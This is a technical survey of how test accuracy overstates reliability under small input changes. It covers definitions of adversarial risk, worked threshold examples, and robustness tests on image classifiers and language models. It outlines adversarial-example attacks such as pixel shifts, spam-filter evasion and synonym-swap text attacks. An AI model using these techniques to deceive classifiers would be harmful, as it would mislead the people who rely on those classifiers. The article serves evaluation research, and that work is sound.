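# Measuring how far test accuracy overstates reliability when inputs change slightly

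## What a test score claims and how small input changes can undercut it

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by testing it on a fixed set of items with known answers. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified items it gets right. A model with high clean accuracy may still fail on the same items after changes that don't affect the right answer, such as faint noise over a photograph, a typo in a question, or a rewording of it. Researchers have documented this in spam filters, image classifiers and language models. The accuracy gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy under such changes. Its size depends heavily on which changes the tester allows and how they combine the results, so a figure for the gap means little without those details.

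### What the score estimates

Suppose a model answers 930 of 1,000 test items correctly. The items matter mainly as a sample from a much larger supply of similar items, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution over inputs and their right answers: the data distribution. What a developer wants to know is the standard risk, the probability that the model errs on an input drawn from that distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write it as

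$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big]$$

Here f is the model, x an input and y its right answer, and the inner bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can run the model on the whole supply, so evaluators average the same bracket over the test set S:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

In the example L_S is 0.07, which is one minus a clean accuracy of 93%.

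Another 1,000 items from the same supply would give a slightly different count. This variation is the score's sampling error. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the standard deviation of the results is √(0.93 × 0.07), about 0.255. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0081. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 93% plus or minus 1.6 points. Halving its width would take four times as many items. For a test set of 10,000, Recht and colleagues put the interval at plus or minus one point at most.

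That interval assumes the questions were drawn from a larger supply, which evaluators do not always have in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly the listed questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the questions that might have been listed. The calculation above suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it gives too wide an interval, because the questions are fixed and the only remaining source of chance is the model's variation from run to run. NIST's *New Report* illustrates this with real scores. Often the larger supply is only a useful assumption. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in second-language teaching, treats its 1,000 tasks as a draw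 from a "hypothetical super-population" of such tasks, although nobody has a full list from which to draw at random.

Even a perfect estimate of the standard risk would not show how well a model handles altered items. The standard risk is an average over the usual supply of inputs, and a photograph with every pixel nudged in the direction that hurts a particular model almost never occurs there, so it carries almost no weight in the average. A model with 93% accuracy on 1,000 unaltered items could have any accuracy on altered copies of them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the general point that a model with a low average error can do arbitrarily badly on any single input.

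People nevertheless make the sensible assumption that a score also holds for slightly changed inputs, which clean accuracy does not test. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual expectation that a model that handles an input well will also give the right class for inputs close enough to it, since tiny changes to an image do not normally change what it shows. People make a similar assumption about wording when they test language models. Each question in a benchmark (a standard test set) is worded in one fixed way, but readers take the result to hold for the many other ways a user might ask it.

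### Perturbations and the error set

A perturbation is any change to an input, whatever its source. The perturbation set of an input contains all the changed versions that a particular measurement allows. For images, researchers often allow every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to such testing, explains that they use this limit because changes this small should not alter the true class. A change that leaves the true class the same is called label-preserving.

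Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a very simple example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the images wrong. Then they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction pushed the sum towards the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%, though people can easily read digits altered by this much. If every pixel shifts by ε, the image has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the sum moves by ε × m × n, so small shifts across many pixels can add up to a large change. Photographs have far more pixels than small digit images, so the shift can be much fainter. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, with an ε of 0.007,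 which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Text has no such natural measure, and the perturbation set is usually a list of rewordings. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a school problem about the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second 50 mm, the third 5 mm less than the second, and the fourth twice the first, for a total of 188 mm. Phi-4, an open-weight language model, answered correctly. It also did so when the question was written in elaborately polite language, when it was recast as a question about an artist's bookshelf display, and when "next" and "following" replaced "second" and "third". When the problem was broken into a string of questions, the model replied that it had insufficient information.

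That last result is somewhat doubtful, because an apparent error on a changed input can come from a mistake in the change itself. The paper prints only part of the failed version, and that part contains none of the four thicknesses. If the rest left them out too, Phi-4's objection was correct. Thakur and colleagues used a second language model to check every rewording and discard any that changed the answer, but they did not measure how well its judgments agree with human ones.

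A model's error set is the set of all inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the error set to relate different kinds of failure. The standard risk is the probability that an input from the data distribution falls inside the error set. Sensitivity to small changes depends on how close the inputs outside the error set are to it. Two models can have the same standard risk even if one model's errors are far from the inputs it gets right and the other's are close to nearly all of them.

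### An attacker, or a way of searching

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and "the adversary" in this literature plays two roles that are easy to confuse.

The adversary is sometimes a person with something to gain. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers got past early filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation. In the paper's model, each alteration has a cost and getting through has a payoff, so the spammer alters a message only when the payoff exceeds the cost, and he avoids changing it so much that it no longer sells anything. Measuring reliability against such an attacker means asking what he wants, what he knows about the model under attack and what resources he has.

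An adversary can also be a search procedure used to test a system, even if nobody wants to harm it. Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure. An adversarial search can find failures that random tests miss. If a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that no chance event within the same perturbation set will cause an error.

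A successful search is harder to interpret because it proves that a small change can cause an error but doesn't show how often chance or an ordinary user would produce one. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, and it had a 1.64% error rate on its test set. Changes tailored to this network, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, raised its error rate on the training images to 100%. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. They concluded that such errors lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling hardly ever hits.

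Ford and colleagues found evidence that the errors caused by random noise and those found by deliberate search are related. They repeatedly added random noise to a photograph of a panda that a classifier recognised, and the classifier labelled about one noisy copy in a thousand "miniature poodle". A deliberate search found an error at a distance of 0.189 from the original, while a typical noisy copy lay at 31.4, more than 160 times as far away. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, the two errors belonged to the same connected region. The slice covers only one photograph, but across several classifiers they also found that the nearest error was usually about as far away as one would expect from the error rate in noise. Even if the search and the noise reach the same set of errors, as these results suggest, the nearest error is not necessarily a likely one.

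Ordinary users also make small changes to inputs. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested language models with typos, extra spaces and split words, without searching for changes that cause errors, as an attacker would. Typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, by roughly 2% on a standard multiple-choice test. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, propose a framing that fits such cases better than the language of attack. They treat an altered input as a fault, as an engineer would treat a failing component, and ask whether performance declines gradually as the fault gets worse.

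### Three reasons why a score can be too high

Sensitivity to small changes is only one way for a model to do worse in use than on its test. The test set may have been lucky, or developers may have tuned their models to it over years of reuse. The inputs in use may also be of a different kind from those in the test. Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by building new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. With S′ for the new test set and D′ for the distribution behind it, the difference between the old and new error rates splits into three parts:

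$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The term L_S − L_D reflects tuning to the old test set, L_D − L_D′ a shift in the kind of inputs, and L_D′ − L_S′ sampling error in the new set. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, with intervals of less than a point either side, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. Tuning does not explain it well either, because each extra point on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained least on the new images. The remaining explanation is a shift in the inputs. The new images were slightly harder, despite the same source and the same labelling instructions. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

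Recht and colleagues compared two sets of different images without altering any, so they had to work out whether the new images were harder. A study of small changes compares each item with an altered copy of itself. A drop in accuracy then cannot come from a harder selection of items, although it can still come from alterations that make an item harder or from a model having memorised the original wording. The distinction between small changes and a shift in inputs is also not sharp. If one user in five makes typos, a test set of clean questions misrepresents the questions the model receives in use. Comparing each clean question with a copy containing typos makes it possible to trace a loss of accuracy to the typos.

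### From spam filters to language models

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, traces the subject to work on spam by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and calls it a misconception that it began with the image results of 2013 and 2014, as many papers say. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and gave efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a linear filter to get past it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that deep image networks fail under changes the eye can hardly detect, and that a change tailored to one network often misleads another trained on different data. Theorists still study the image problem, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows. Work on language grew more slowly at first, then quickly. Of the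 eleven earlier studies with which Romanou and colleagues compare their own, the oldest dates from 2021 and eight appeared in 2024.

### What a measurement has to settle

Measuring the gap requires four choices, and their order matters because each depends on the one before.

Measuring reliability under small input changes first requires a definition of error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three in use. They compare the model's answer on the changed input with its own earlier answer, with the right answer to the original, or with the right answer to the changed version. The three definitions agree in easy cases but give different results in others, possibly including the four books.

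The evaluator then chooses which changes to allow. Limiting pixel changes to 0.007 measures something different from limiting them to 0.25, and testing typos measures something different from testing paraphrases.

The evaluator must then combine many answers per item into one figure. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in ten wordings. Model A gets 50 questions right in every wording and the other 50 wrong in every wording. Model B gets every question right in five of the ten wordings. Both average 50%, but a user who needs the right answer every time can rely on model A for half the questions and on model B for none. A user who can check an answer and try again may do better with model B. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) objects to averages over wordings for this reason, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise recommends reporting several figures side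 by side. The way answers are combined can change the score greatly. On 500 school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wordings, but 38.2% when Thakur and colleagues also required a right answer to every rewording.

Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough to estimate an average. Estimating a worst case usually requires a search, and a weak search misses errors, which makes the model look more reliable than it is.

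## Defining an error on a changed input

When Phi-4 received the changed book problem, it answered that there was not enough information. That answer differs from both its own answer to the original question and the correct answer to the original question, but it may be the correct answer to the changed question. Researchers have used all three comparisons to define an error, often under the same name. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other.

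### Three comparisons

Write h(x) for the model's answer to an input x, c(x) for the right answer, and x′ for a changed version of x. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three conditions under which x′ counts as an error:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer has moved, whether or not it was right.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The tester treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, and the model fails to recover the right answer to x.
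- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about x′ itself, so x′ lies in its error set.

Each condition gives its own adversarial risk, the probability that at least one allowed change to a random input causes an error. If B_r(x) contains every input within distance r of x, including x itself, the three risks are

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{PC}_r(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_r(x): h(x')\neq h(x)\big]$$

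$$\mathrm{Risk}^{CI}_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_r(x): h(x')\neq c(x)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{ER}_r(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists x'\in B_r(x): h(x')\neq c(x')\big]$$

Instead of fixing r and asking how often an error is possible, a tester can ask how far an input must move, on average, before an error appears:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\inf\{r:\ \text{some } x'\in B_r(x)\text{ counts as an error}\}\big]$$

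A larger distance means a more robust model. An input that the model already gets wrong contributes a distance of zero under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, but not under the prediction-change definition, because the model's answer still has to change. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines the prediction-change distance only for models that give more than one answer, since no change to the input can alter a constant model's answer.

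The definitions agree if the model was right on the original input, so that h(x) = c(x), and every allowed change keeps the right answer the same, so that c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption "truth proximity". Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions identical. Prediction change agrees with them only if the model was also right on the original input, and a model with 93% clean accuracy is wrong on 7% of those inputs.

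### One model, three risks

A model with a single numerical input shows how much the definitions can differ. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and 0 for smaller inputs. The model predicts 1 only for inputs of 0.6 or more, so it is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, and its standard risk is 0.10. The tester allows changes of up to 0.05 in either direction.

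Under the prediction-change definition, an input counts as an error if a shift of 0.05 can move it across 0.6, where the model's answer switches. These inputs lie between 0.55 and 0.65, so the risk is 0.10.

The corrupted-instance risk is 0.15. Inputs below 0.5 have the right answer 0, and they add no errors because none of them can reach 0.6, where the model starts to output 1. Inputs from 0.5 up have the right answer 1, and the model gets them wrong if they are below 0.6 or can move below it, which covers everything from 0.5 to 0.65.

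Under the error-region definition, an input counts toward the risk if it lies within 0.05 of an input the model gets wrong. The model is wrong from 0.5 to 0.6, so the inputs that count run from 0.45 to 0.65, and the risk is 0.20.

Subtracting the standard risk of 0.10 leaves a gap of 0 under prediction change, 0.05 under corrupted instance and 0.10 under error region, for the same model and the same changes. The gap of 0 occurs because the range of inputs whose answer can change (0.55 to 0.65) happens to be as long as the range the model gets wrong (0.5 to 0.6), although the two ranges only partly overlap. The average distance to an error differs less between the definitions, at 0.26, 0.255 and 0.205 respectively.

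The error-region risk is higher than the corrupted-instance risk because of the inputs between 0.45 and 0.5. The model correctly predicts 0 for these inputs. When a small shift moves one past 0.5, the correct label becomes 1, but the model still predicts 0. Comparing that prediction with the original input's label misses the error, because the original label is also 0.

Two more models on the same task show what each definition rewards. One is perfect and switches at 0.5. The other always says 0.

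| The model says 1 | Standard risk | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.6 up | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| from 0.5 up (perfect) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| never | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The constant model has the best possible score under prediction change. The perfect model has a risk of 0.10 under both prediction change and corrupted instance, because an input at 0.48 can move to 0.52, where the right answer is different and the model's prediction correctly changes.

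Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an extreme example of this. They divide the line into stripes of width ε whose right answers alternate between 0 and 1, and allow changes of up to ε, which is enough to move any input into a stripe with the other answer. The perfect classifier has a standard risk of 0 and a corrupted-instance risk of 1, while a model that always outputs 1 has a risk of 0.5 on both. Anyone choosing by corrupted-instance risk would pick the constant model. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give a similar example with strings of bits, where the right answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the right answer, so even the true rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. For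 this reason they prefer the error-region definition, which they call "exact in the ball". They also point out that either risk can be the larger, as the first two rows of the table illustrate.

These are good arguments against the corrupted-instance formula as a general definition, but they all depend on changes that alter the right answer. If the tester allows only label-preserving changes, the perfect model has a risk of 0 under all three definitions. So for measuring the accuracy gap, whether the perturbation set preserves the right answers matters more than which of the two label-based formulas the tester uses.

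### How large the disagreement can be

Diochnos and colleagues worked out the difference for a simple learning problem. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and distance is the number of bits flipped. The right answer is "yes" exactly when every bit on a certain list equals 1, a rule known as a monotone conjunction. The model has learned its own list, which may be too long or too short. The true list has length |c| and the learned list has length |h|.

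They proved that the average distance to an error under prediction change is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the length of the learned list. Under corrupted instance, it lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Both distances therefore grow with |h|, regardless of the true list's length. Under the error-region definition, the distance is infinite if the two lists are identical. Otherwise, it lies between m/16 and m + 1, where m is the length of the shorter list.

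To see what this means for a trained model, they ran an algorithm called FIND-S on 7,232 random examples, each a string of 100 bits. It starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that equals 0 in a "yes" example. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes", so the examples almost always include none and the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The resulting model outputs "no" for practically every input and is wrong on about one in a million.

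This model outputs "yes" only when all 100 bits are 1. About half of them already are, so the average distance is about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. The error-region distance is only about 10, because about 10 flips set the 20 bits that matter to 1, which makes "yes" the right answer while the model still outputs "no".

The risks differ even more. With 21 flips allowed, the paper's formulas give this model an adversarial risk of 1 under the error-region definition, about one in a million under the corrupted-instance definition, and about two in a billion under the prediction-change definition.

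How much the three definitions disagree depends on the model as well as the task. Diochnos and colleagues also tested an algorithm that, at the accuracy they asked for, considers only lists of at most 8 bits. When the true list had 20 bits or more, the algorithm's average distances were almost the same under all three definitions.

They conclude that the error-region definition should be the default, because it is the only one that guarantees the model is wrong about the changed input. But the 10 flips in the FIND-S example change the true answer from "no" to "yes". Someone worried that a model ignores relevant information would want to count these flips, while a test of whether the model withstands harmless changes would exclude them and find no such weakness here.

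### Boundary risk

Many papers report how much the adversarial risk exceeds the standard risk. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, call this difference the boundary risk:

$$\mathrm{BR}(h)=\mathrm{Risk}^{CI}_r(h,c)-\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq c(x)\big]$$

It cannot be negative under the corrupted-instance definition. The set B_r(x) includes x itself. If the model is wrong on x, then x′ = x already satisfies h(x′) ≠ c(x), so every ordinary error is also an adversarial one. The adversarial errors therefore contain the ordinary errors, and their probability is at least as large. Subtracting leaves the inputs that the model gets right at first but wrong after some allowed change:

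$$\mathrm{BR}(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=c(x)\ \text{and}\ \exists x'\in B_r(x): h(x')\neq h(x)\big]$$

In the threshold example, these are the inputs between 0.6 and 0.65, so the boundary risk is 0.05. Zhang and colleagues had introduced the same split in 2019, under the name "boundary error", and used it to build a training method that balances the two parts. Some authors include the condition in the definition of an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the term only if the model was right on the original input and gives a different answer to the changed one.

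Boundary risk is the accuracy gap under the worst-case measure, calculated as clean accuracy minus worst-case accuracy. Javanmard and Mehrabi report that the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the time was 60%, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and no extra training data. The model that achieved this had a clean accuracy of 85%, so its boundary risk was about 25 points.

The proof requires the tester to include the original among the allowed versions and to hold the label fixed. If the tester scores only altered copies, accuracy can go up, because some alterations happen to correct a wrong answer. Subtracting standard risk from prediction-change risk can also give a negative number, such as −0.50 for the constant model in the table.

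### Measuring against a reference classifier

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the idea of an excess over ordinary error but stop counting changes that alter the right answer. They compare the model with a reference classifier g, which for images would be human vision. A change δ of size at most ε is adversarial only if the model agreed with the reference on the original, the reference gives the same answer before and after the change, and the model no longer agrees with it. The adversarial risk is then

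$$R_{adv}(h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}\big(\mathbf{1}[h(x+\delta)\neq g(x)]-\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq g(x)]\big)\Big]$$

If the reference is the true rule in the threshold example, the original model has a risk of 0.05. The perfect model has a risk of 0, whereas its boundary risk was 0.10. The constant model also has a risk of 0, because all its failures are ordinary errors, so this figure has to appear next to the standard risk. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes changes that alter the true label, but it counts a mistake on the unchanged input as an adversarial error with a change of size zero. This definition includes both kinds of failure and gives the original model a risk of 0.15.

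Suggala and colleagues were responding to several papers that had argued that accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict. They proved that if the best possible classifier is used as the reference, any model that minimises the sum of standard risk and their adversarial risk is also a best possible classifier, so the conflict disappears. Under the usual definition of adversarial risk, this holds only if the best classifier never changes its answer within distance ε of an input. They checked this on artificial data in two squares, each a distance of 1 from the boundary between the classes, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Training against changes of up to 1 left the standard risk at 0.30, the lowest possible, but training against larger changes could raise it.

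Fragile models still score badly under their definition. Their paper also constructs classifiers whose standard risk is within 0.02 of the best possible but whose adversarial risk, under this definition, is at least 0.95. The definition is harder to use in practice because someone has to find out how the reference classifier labels each changed input.

### Which labels a tester needs

Prediction change can be measured without labels, and the corrupted-instance definition needs only the original input's label, which every benchmark already has. The error-region definition needs a label for every changed input, which is why testers typically cannot measure it, according to Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Liu likewise finds the corrupted-instance version more convenient. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*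 (2026) defines robust accuracy by the original's label and notes that the value measured with actual attacks is only an upper bound, since attacks can miss errors.

The corrupted-instance definition is the natural choice for a labelled benchmark with label-preserving changes. It measures accuracy, and it agrees with the error-region definition if the changes do preserve the correct label. The error-region definition suits theory and tasks where the tester can compute the right answer to any changed input, such as an arithmetic problem whose numbers have changed. It is the better choice if many inputs lie close to a boundary where the correct answer changes. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts it on those grounds.

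Prediction change suits unlabelled data and questions about consistency, such as whether two users who word a request differently get the same answer. On its own, it is a poor measure of reliability because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a network that always makes the same wrong prediction satisfies it perfectly. Papers sometimes switch between definitions without saying so. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines an adversarial example by comparing the prediction with the true label, but describes probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. A scan that the model misdiagnoses in the same way under every change would therefore count as a failure under the first definition and as perfectly robust under the second.

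A tester cannot get around this by combining clean accuracy with the share of answers that stay the same. Liu offers a formula for the purpose, for a single specified change to each input. It assumes that all classes are equally common, both in the data and among the model's answers. With A for clean accuracy, A* for the share of unchanged answers and Ã for accuracy on the changed inputs, the formula is equivalent to

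$$\tilde{A}=A\,A^{*}+(1-A)(1-A^{*})$$

The first term covers right answers that stay the same, and the second covers wrong answers that become right when they change. The formula holds only if there are two classes and right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. Suppose a two-class model has 90% clean accuracy and 10% of its answers change. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If all the changed answers were originally right, the true accuracy on the changed inputs is 80%, and if they were all originally wrong, it is 100%. To find the true accuracy, the tester has to compare the changed answers with the labels.

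### Bounding adversarial risk without a test set

Testers normally estimate these risks on items that the model did not see in training, but some kinds of model don't require this. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk from the training data alone. Its main case is support vector regression, which predicts a number by fitting a band around a line or curve. An ordinary error occurs when the true value falls outside the band, and an adversarial error occurs when at least one allowed change would put the point outside it. If the changes affect only the inputs, this is the corrupted-instance definition applied to numeric predictions.

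The method counts the training points that have at least one allowed version outside the band. This count would be too optimistic by itself, because the training procedure fitted the band to these points. Campi and colleagues therefore add the points that touch the band's edge, which show how closely it follows the data. They call the total, s, the adversarial complexity. Two equations use s and the number of training points, N, to give a lower and an upper bound on the risk. Both bounds converge to s/N as N grows, and they hold for any data distribution at a confidence level that the user sets.

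In an artificial example with 500 points, a band fitted without regard to input changes had a complexity of 24, which puts its adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11% with 99.99% confidence. A band about 13% wider, fitted to account for the changes, had a complexity of 7 and an adversarial risk of at most 5.5% at the same confidence level.

They also tried the method on NASA flight data from a scale-model aircraft, predicting lift from two angles. They trained on 1,350 points from 12 flights and treated the differences in four further flights as the perturbation. For an ordinary band, the bounds were 4.8% and 12.0%, and the estimate from the four flights was 7.6%. For a band fitted to withstand changes, the bounds were 0.20% and 2.93%, and the estimate was 1.36%. Both estimates fall inside the bounds, but this is weak confirmation because each is four times the raw error rate on the new flights.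 That correction overstates the risk in one respect and understates it in another, and Campi and colleagues say they hoped the two would cancel out.

The theory covers models trained by convex optimisation, in which any local minimum is also the global one. Deep networks are not usually trained this way, so the bounds do not apply to image classifiers or language models. For language models, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a guarantee against random changes, though it requires separate data. Suppose a check shows, for 900 of 1,000 fresh examples, that the model withstands a random change to the example with probability at least 1 − φ. Then, with 95% confidence, the model withstands a random change to a random input with probability at least 0.857 × (1 − φ). The drop from 0.9 to 0.857 allows for sampling error in the 1,000 examples.

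## Choosing changes that leave the right answer the same

If an evaluator scores changed inputs against the original answers, the changes must leave those answers correct. They should also match the problem the evaluator is concerned about, such as sensor noise, a user's typo or a spammer's edit.

### What each kind of change stands for

| Change | What it mostly represents | How it can alter the right answer |
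|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes within a size limit | An attacker, or a search for the worst case | A large limit leaves room to draw a different object |
| Random noise and blur | Chance, such as a poor sensor or a moving camera | The detail that decides the answer disappears |
| Small shifts and rotations | Chance, such as the position of the camera | A 6 that turns far enough becomes a 9 |
| Typos and spacing errors | Ordinary users | The error lands in a number, a symbol or a word like "not" |
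| Prompt format and order of options | Ordinary users and software developers | One option refers to another by its letter |
| Paraphrase | Ordinary users | A condition or a technical term goes missing |
| Added irrelevant text | Ordinary users, or an attacker | The extra text turns out to matter |

A tester who adds typos at random imitates careless typing, while one who tries thousands and keeps the most damaging imitates an attacker. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) kept to ordinary variation in *SCORE* by choosing ten prompts without tuning them to raise or lower accuracy.

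For pixel changes, the limit applies to a norm, which is a single number for the size of a change. If δ_i is the change to pixel i, the two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm combines the changes across the whole picture, while the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L∞ norm of 0.3 and an L2 norm of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 for both norms. An L∞ limit of 0.3 therefore rules out the single-pixel change but allows changing every pixel by 0.3, which is much easier to notice. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel also exceeds the limit, because pixels along the edge of a stroke switch between black and white. Shifts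 and rotations therefore need their own perturbation set.

Typing errors need a strength setting as well. By default, Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, and in a separate test they inserted one to ten extra spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few people make that many errors, so these settings are closer to a stress test than to a sample of real questions. In programming tasks, models also copied split words into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right.

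Changing only a question's format can still alter the task. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the options, renamed A to D as U to X, put the options before the question, and asked for a separate judgment on every option. They argue that someone who has mastered a question should do equally well when judging each option separately. But a test-taker can often find the best of four options by elimination without being able to judge each one alone, so this version requires more than the original.

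Added text counts as irrelevant only if someone who knows the subject agrees that it is. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments that inserted unrelated text into school mathematics problems, and others that added irrelevant patient characteristics to medical questions. Anyone can see that a remark about the weather doesn't affect the answer to a sum, but a clinician has to check the medical questions, because a patient's age or background can change a diagnosis.

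### Image changes that alter the true class

Using a norm limit means assuming that every image within it has the same true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original without exceeding the limit. People then labelled the altered images, and a change counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

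The program's changes led people to label the digit differently in 21% of cases with an L∞ limit of 0.3, and in 37% with a limit of 0.4. When people made the changes by hand, the figures were 26% and 88%. None of the unmodified digits changed label. These limits are large, since at 0.5 every digit could become the same uniform grey.

They then tested the altered digits on a model with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within 0.4 could move its answer away from the correct original label. The model agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was sound, but the model kept giving the original digit after the picture had changed into a different digit. A tester who marks against the original labels would count those answers as right.

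This failure is called *excessive invariance*. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of oversensitivity to meaningless changes. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand norm-bounded changes were more prone to it than ordinary ones.

The norm is also a poor guide to whether a change to a photograph leaves the right answer the same. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 distance of 19, and showed random noise of the same size for comparison. They ran their main experiment on images of digits because nobody had trained models to withstand such large changes on any other images.

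A better distance formula is hard to find. If a formula always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could use it to classify a new picture by giving it the class of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding such a formula is therefore at least as hard as solving the original task. In practice, testers either keep the limit on changes small or ask people to label the changed pictures. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) relies on human labels after finding that an earlier automated method did not determine the new labels correctly.

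### Synonyms that change the meaning

Many early attacks on text classifiers swapped words for supposed synonyms until the classifier's answer changed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge the results of two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one case, TextFooler turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and replaced "riveting" with "baffling". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would accept the new label as correct.

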